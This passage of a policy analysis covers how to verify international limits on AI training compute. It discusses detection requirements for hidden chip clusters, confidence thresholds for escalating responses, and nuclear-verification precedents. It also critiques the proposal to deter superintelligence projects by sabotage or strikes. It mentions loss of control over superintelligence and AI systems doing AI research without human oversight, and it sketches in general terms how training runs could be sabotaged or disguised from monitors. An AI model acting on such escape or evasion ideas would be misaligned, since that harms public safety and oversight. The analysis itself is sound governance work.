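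The figures in this table are illustrative choices or are calculated from such choices. They show how the requirements change with the aim, and another analyst could reasonably choose different values. The last column assumes that the monitor's errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve.

| Aim | Violation that matters | Time to detect it | Detection probability | False alarms per year | Standard error the monitor can afford |
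|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | Unreported run at twice the threshold | 1 year after the run | 50% | 10% per company | A factor of 1.7 in the run's compute |
| Early warning | 1,000,000 hidden H100s | 90 days | 70% | 10% per country | 5.5% of 10 million chips |
| Pacing | 20% more research compute than allowed | 6 months | 80% | 5% per company | 0.8% of the company's compute |
| Cap of 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 hidden H100s | 60 days | 90% | 2% per country | 0.3% of 10 million chips |
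| Near-total ban | 10,000 hidden H100s | 70 days | 99% | 1% per country | 0.02% of 10 million chips |

A chip count for the ban would have to be about 250 times as accurate as one for early warning, mainly because the violation is 100 times smaller. The stricter probabilities account for a factor of only about 2.6. Whether negotiators set the detection probability at 90% or 99% may therefore matter less than how small a violation they want to detect. After two years of algorithmic progress, the count would need to be another nine times as accurate, with a standard error of about 240 chips in 10 million.

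The time limits also depend on how quickly governments can respond. If governments took 60 days instead of 30 to respond to a broken cap, the time left to detect 100,000 chips would fall from 60 days to 30.

### Whether a small hidden project matters

Plan A can tolerate a hidden project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents because it expects open AI research to use about 200 times as much compute. But MIRI worries about clusters of a few thousand chips or fewer. Both positions could be right, because they concern different plans.

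Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, described a similar relationship for nuclear weapons in 1961. SIPRI summarises his argument as a curve on which the amount of inspection rises as the permitted number of weapons falls. Ten hidden weapons make little difference if each side is allowed 5,000, but could be decisive if each is allowed 50. If none are allowed, even one or two might matter, so inspection would have to be almost perfect.

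A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s shows the same effect for AI. Under Plan A, it would have a thousandth of the compute of open research, and unless its researchers were far more efficient, they would mostly rediscover what others had already published. Under MIRI's ban, the cluster could do 10^24 FLOP of training every seven hours. In ten months it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, which the earlier formula converts to a lead of more than six years. If the ban on research worked, developers who obeyed it would not be narrowing that lead.

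In reply to a reader, one of Plan A's authors accepted much of this. He agreed that a secret project of about 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, but might gain one if governments had dismantled the chip industry and stopped AI development. Such a project could spend ten years improving its algorithms while talks about ending the pause continued. If it made them ten times more efficient, its 100,000 chips would do the work of a million.

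Plan A has a disadvantage here because it makes research public, so a covert team could use the new algorithms too. Under a ban that stopped research, the team would have to make its own discoveries, with no published work to build on. Under Plan A, the team would remain 200 times behind in compute as long as both sides used the same algorithms. To close that gap, it would need an algorithmic advantage worth nearly five years of progress at the usual rate. But public improvements would reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model everywhere.

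This difference between ratios and absolute numbers explains much of the dispute. Plan A compares the hidden project with the permitted ones because it is concerned with whether a cheater could overtake everyone else. MIRI is concerned with whether anyone could build superintelligence before it is safe, and says the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. In MIRI's view, if 500,000 chips are enough to build a dangerous system, the danger remains even if careful developers hold 100 million others, unless those developers build superintelligence first and can provide protection.

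Krass objects that Wiesner's curve didn't predict how governments behaved. The curve implies that demands for verification should have eased as the superpowers' arsenals grew substantially after 1961, but the demands became stricter. Krass thinks suspicion may rise with the number of weapons, while Wiesner assumed it would stay constant. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic of ten weapons among 50, but it matters for Plan A because two governments that each own tens of millions of chips might refuse to tolerate a small hidden project even if they have good reason to tolerate it.

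Permitting a lot of compute also creates a danger that detection can't remove. A country with millions of legal chips could openly leave the agreement and start a huge training run the same day. Rusk's third requirement, that a treaty be safe even if the other side abandons it, was meant to address this danger. MIRI recognises the problem in its own plan, which allows existing chips to remain in monitored facilities. It says that if governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

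### What current laws and agreements specify

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 specifies how likely monitoring must be to detect a violation. The Commission's 30% tolerance is the closest thing to a numerical standard, but it allows for honest error and doesn't set the probability of catching a company that cheats.

MIRI's proposal sets exact limits on FLOP and chips, but its verification standard requires only that the parties be able to check compliance "to their satisfaction". This may be realistic, since the United States and China would judge the chance of cheating differently and accept different risks. The standard also allows either country to decide later that it is not satisfied.

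Two initiatives from September 2026 are less specific still. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures check a company from inside and don't set a standard for detecting violations. The United States and China also announced a dialogue on advanced AI that month, but it began with no agreed limit on compute to verify.

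A government can have its own probability figure even when a public agreement leaves it out. In 1961 a panel of experts advising the Kennedy administration estimated how well American instruments could detect Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests without inspections. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* gives a 60% to 90% chance of detecting and identifying surface explosions of five kilotons or more.

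## How sure a government should be before acting on a remote signal

The 1961 panel's percentages described how well American instruments would work before any alarm. After an alarm, a government has to decide what its evidence justifies. Suppose satellite images show large cooling towers beside a small building that isn't on any list of declared data centres. The images would be a good reason to take more pictures or ask the other government about the building, but a poor reason for sanctions and a worse one for a missile strike.

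### A ladder of responses

Let A be the harm a response does if the suspected country is innocent, and B the good it does if the country is guilty. If P is the probability of a violation, given the evidence, the response does more good than harm on average when P × B is greater than (1 − P) × A. Rearranged, this is

P > A / (A + B)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold for that response. The ratios in the table are illustrative.

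| Response | What a mistake costs | A ÷ B | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer observation | Satellite time and analysts' hours | 1/49 | 2% |
| Private query | The other side learns what the monitor can see | 1/9 | 10% |
| Request for access | A quarrel, or concessions in return for a visit | 1/3 | 25% |
| Public accusation | Lost credibility and a weaker agreement | 3 | 75% |
| Sanctions | Economic damage and retaliation | 9 | 90% |
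| Force | Deaths, and possibly a war | 49 | 98% |

In the earlier example of two violators among 1,000 sites, the probability of a violation was about 3.5% after one alarm, 39% after two independent alarms, and 92% after three. By these thresholds, one alarm justifies only a closer look, two justify asking for a visit, and three justify sanctions but not force.

Milder responses, such as a private query or a request for a visit, also produce evidence. Analysts can check the answer to a query against later images, and a visit may settle the matter, but a refusal to allow one is much weaker evidence. Suppose a violator would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent but secretive government 60%. If the probability of a violation was 25% before the request, a refusal raises it to only 33%, which is far too low for a public accusation.

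The threshold for a drastic response also depends on whether something else could stop the project. Suppose a mistaken strike would do as much harm as a justified one would prevent. If nothing else could stop the project, the threshold would be 50%. If an inspection had a 90% chance of stopping it, the strike would add only a tenth as much benefit, and the threshold would rise to 91%. A government that discovers a violation too late for an inspection may therefore feel justified in acting on weaker evidence.

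### What "high confidence" means

Leaders usually receive P in words rather than as a number. The American rules for those words are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It gives analysts seven terms for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
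| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These bands are wide enough to affect decisions about the more severe responses. If analysts call a violation "very likely", they may mean 80%, which is too low for sanctions in the example above, or 95%, which is high enough. "Almost certain" can mean a chance of being wrong anywhere from one in 20 to one in 100. A leader who is considering force should ask analysts for a numerical probability.

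Confidence is a separate judgement about how well supported the probability is. ODNI says it may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

An analyst can therefore have high confidence in a probability far below 90%. Suppose inspectors have visited hundreds of similar buildings and found AI chips in three out of ten. The analyst could have high confidence that the next such building is unlikely to contain any. A single informant, by contrast, might make a violation seem likely but leave the analyst with low confidence, because one more report could change the estimate completely. If a government can wait, low confidence is a reason to collect more evidence before it escalates.

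Intelligence agencies have no standard definitions for their levels of confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence officers, the agencies mostly agreed on the labels "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on the criteria for each. They all gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

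The two scales aren't fully independent either. The university calls it nonsensical for an analyst to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then report low confidence in that judgement, because evidence too weak to support confidence can't support near-certainty. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for the quality of the sources, which would have kept the two ratings separate, but it dropped the experiment.

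A confidence level also applies only to the exact claim it accompanies. In 2005, American analysts had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). In 2007, they had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Both could be true, since a government can stop work and still want the weapons. Yet according to a CIA case study, the later judgement seemed to undercut both the argument for military action and President Bush's campaign for sanctions.

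Analysts can be much surer of what a photograph shows than of what it means. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent distinguishes what a reconnaissance camera recorded at a known position from the judgement that the place is "almost certainly a military airfield". A claim that the country might later extend the runways for its bombers is more speculative still. For AI, the equivalent claims would be that a building has twelve cooling towers, that it is almost certainly a data centre, and that its owner may train a prohibited model there. Even excellent evidence of the cooling towers does little to support the claim about training.

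### Kumchang-ni, 1998–99

In 1989 American satellites photographed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ni in North Korea, which agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in 1994. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* says suspicion grew when analysts learned that the same military construction crew had built the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Some thought, based on the amount of excavated soil, that the tunnels could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

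The suspicion became public in August 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported that intelligence analysts believed the site would be one or the other within two to six years, but that national security officials had reached no conclusion. A week later, the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998) summarised press reports that Defense Intelligence Agency experts leaned towards an industrial or military purpose unrelated to the nuclear programme.

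Quinones (1998) argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the photographs couldn't settle the question. He had been the State Department's North Korea desk officer and had visited the country thirteen times. He wrote that North Korea put factories and most military installations underground because its leaders remembered American bombing during the Korean War. At one mountain resort, thousands of workers were tunnelling to build an exhibition hall for gifts to Kim Jong Il. If innocent tunnels are that common, another large tunnel has a likelihood ratio not far above one. Quinones recommended a visit and said a refusal would be a reason for concern.

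Washington asked for repeated access to the site. North Korea first demanded $300 million, but according to the Arms Control Association it settled in March 1999 for a programme to help it grow potatoes. The United States continued to send large amounts of food aid and insisted that this was purely humanitarian. According to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million.

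Fourteen Americans went to North Korea in May 1999, nine months after the story broke. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account of the visit. Over several days, the team measured and filmed all the underground areas at the main complex. They found unfinished tunnels that were mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports that the US government concluded the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant and was poorly suited to either.

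The alarm was therefore false, at least as a report of an existing violation, and the visit, the third step on the ladder, was enough to show it. But the visit didn't establish what the tunnels were for. The State Department said that it wouldn't have expected to see anything but construction equipment at that stage, and that the site could still house a nuclear plant if it were substantially changed. A second visit in May 2000 found the tunnels unchanged (U.S. State Department, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000).

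### Iraq, 2002–03

The evidence on Iraq's weapons included aluminium tubes that analysts thought were for uranium centrifuges, satellite images of lorries at suspected chemical weapons sites, and a defector's account of mobile biological laboratories. *Explaining Uncertainties*, a chapter of a US Senate report, records that the analysts' October 2002 estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. A chapter on chemical weapons with the same title shows that they also had high confidence that Iraq already possessed chemical and biological weapons. The National Intelligence University points out that the estimate didn't explain its confidence levels.

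Another judgement on the high-confidence list was "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs." This reasoning was dangerous because analysts who have decided that a programme exists can treat every failed search as proof of good concealment, and then no evidence can lower their estimate. Some of the positive evidence was also misleading. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the apparent rise in activity at the chemical sites may have come partly from the United States photographing them more often.

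Iraq provides no detection time to measure because it had no active programme. American investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The inspections should have reduced the estimated probability of a nuclear violation, but the invading governments went straight to the most severe response.

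### Al Kibar, 2007

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001. Outer walls and a roof hid its shape, so from above it looked like a large, plain building. American analysts noticed it in 2005 but couldn't tell what it was. They recognised it as a reactor in the spring of 2007, about six years after work began, when Israel gave them photographs taken inside during construction that showed features of a North Korean reactor design.

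American officials had high confidence that it was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They could think of no other likely purpose, but they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium. Their low confidence reflected this missing evidence and didn't mean that they thought a weapons programme was improbable.

Israel asked the United States to bomb the site. President Bush refused because his agencies couldn't confirm a weapons programme, and he proposed diplomacy instead. Israel destroyed the building itself in September 2007. Both governments had much the same evidence, but Israel expected to lose more by waiting, so it needed less certainty to act. It also had little time, since bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely had been.

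### Fordow, 2009

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. The IAEA later saw signs of construction in satellite images taken between 2002 and 2004, and work resumed in 2006. In September 2009, up to seven years after construction began, the American, British and French leaders publicly announced the plant's existence and said their agencies had been watching it for years.

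Iran had told the IAEA about the plant four days before the announcement, possibly because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Inspectors visited in October and found space for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. The governments had been right that this was an enrichment plant, and had exposed it before it could enrich any uranium. Its purpose remained in dispute. The United States argued that the plant was too small to supply a power station but large enough to make material for weapons, while Iran said it was peaceful.

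Waiting to go public gave the three governments time to strengthen their case, and an inspection could then confirm it. Years of sanctions and negotiations followed before the United States bombed the plant in June 2025.

### The programmes missing from the record

These four cases can't show how often remote monitoring works, because the record includes only the secret sites that somebody found. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli institute that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, says that outsiders learned of several Iranian facilities only from Iran's own nuclear archive, which Israeli agents stole in 2018. If so, those sites would still be missing from the record without the theft.

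The same problem makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose a government has ten secret sites, and each has a 10% chance of being discovered every year. After five years, outsiders will have found about four, and those will have taken an average of 2.8 years each to find. The average for all ten is ten years, which is longer because it includes the slow discoveries that haven't happened yet.

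False alarms are also missing from the historical record. If a government quietly asks about a suspicious building and gets a convincing answer, historians may never hear of it. Kumchang-ni is well known because somebody leaked it to the press.

Allison and Herzog (2025) think in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that, for much of the period after the Cold War, a state was unlikely to develop nuclear weapons undetected because nuclear plants are large and the material is difficult to obtain. Assembling a weapon is much harder to see because it can be done in small laboratories, so monitors have concentrated on uranium and plutonium production. The nuclear record is therefore most relevant to AI projects that need large sites. States also tend to reveal a finished bomb eventually by testing it, whereas a state could use a secret AI model for years without giving a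 comparable sign.

### Deterring AI projects by sabotage or strike

Some proposals would have governments reach the top of the ladder without an agreement or inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that states can deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to disable the attempt. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

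The argument starts with a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. The state has a strong reason to stop the project, because everyone is in danger if the rival loses control of the superintelligence, and the rival may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control.

It also has the means. Its spies could bribe employees to tamper with training data, and its hackers could degrade a training run or attack the cooling and power supply. As a last resort, it could use missiles, which above-ground data centres currently cannot defend against. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could attack it during construction. Since every major power can expect this response, none should find it worthwhile to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this is already the default and requires no long treaty negotiations.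 They think a voluntary halt would fail because nobody could verify it.

Their escalation ladder goes from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They rank these steps by severity but don't say how sure a state should be before taking each one. In their account, a state can expect an attack if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so a mistaken belief could lead to one.

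The threshold formula shows why this is dangerous. If a government thinks that stopping the project is worth nine times the harm of a mistaken strike, its threshold for force falls to 10%. It might then bomb a data centre that its own analysts consider "very unlikely" to be a threat. A better estimate of the harm would include the risk of war between nuclear powers, which would raise the threshold. A smaller benefit would raise it too, and the benefit may be smaller than it seems because a country can replace destroyed chips and a strike may only delay the project.

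The main practical objection is that signals from outside may not show what a data centre is training. Experiments with disguised workloads suggest that even readings taken close to the chips can miss training that an operator is trying to hide. Detecting training might also not be enough. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe one danger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Much of that computation would be inference, so from outside it could look like a service for customers.

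The published evidence supports the claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but only for large sites whose owners made little effort to hide them.

One of several replies from Hendrycks and colleagues is that states would not rely on outside signals, because a spy could read internal messages at most AI companies by exploiting a flaw in a phone or in workplace software. The Al Kibar case supports this, since photographs taken inside the site settled what satellite images couldn't. But a project that expects spies can isolate its networks, and a government may be unable to show stolen evidence to its allies without exposing the source.

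A mistake does less damage with covert sabotage than with a strike, which is a reason to require less certainty before acting. But if the victim recognises the sabotage, it may start the escalation that the attacker wanted to avoid. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that training runs are unpredictable, so an attack could pass for an ordinary fault. An attack that the victim mistakes for a fault can't deter it, though.

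Their most persuasive reply is that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. They also suggest that an AI system could examine a site's code and report only whether the site was complying, though they call this speculative. The threat of sabotage would then help enforce verification rather than replace it.

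Inspectors would need access quickly. Access to Kumchang-ni took nine months of publicity and bargaining, but 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The threatened country must also believe that a clean inspection would prevent an attack. Iraq was invaded even though it had admitted inspectors in 2002 and they had found no revived nuclear programme.
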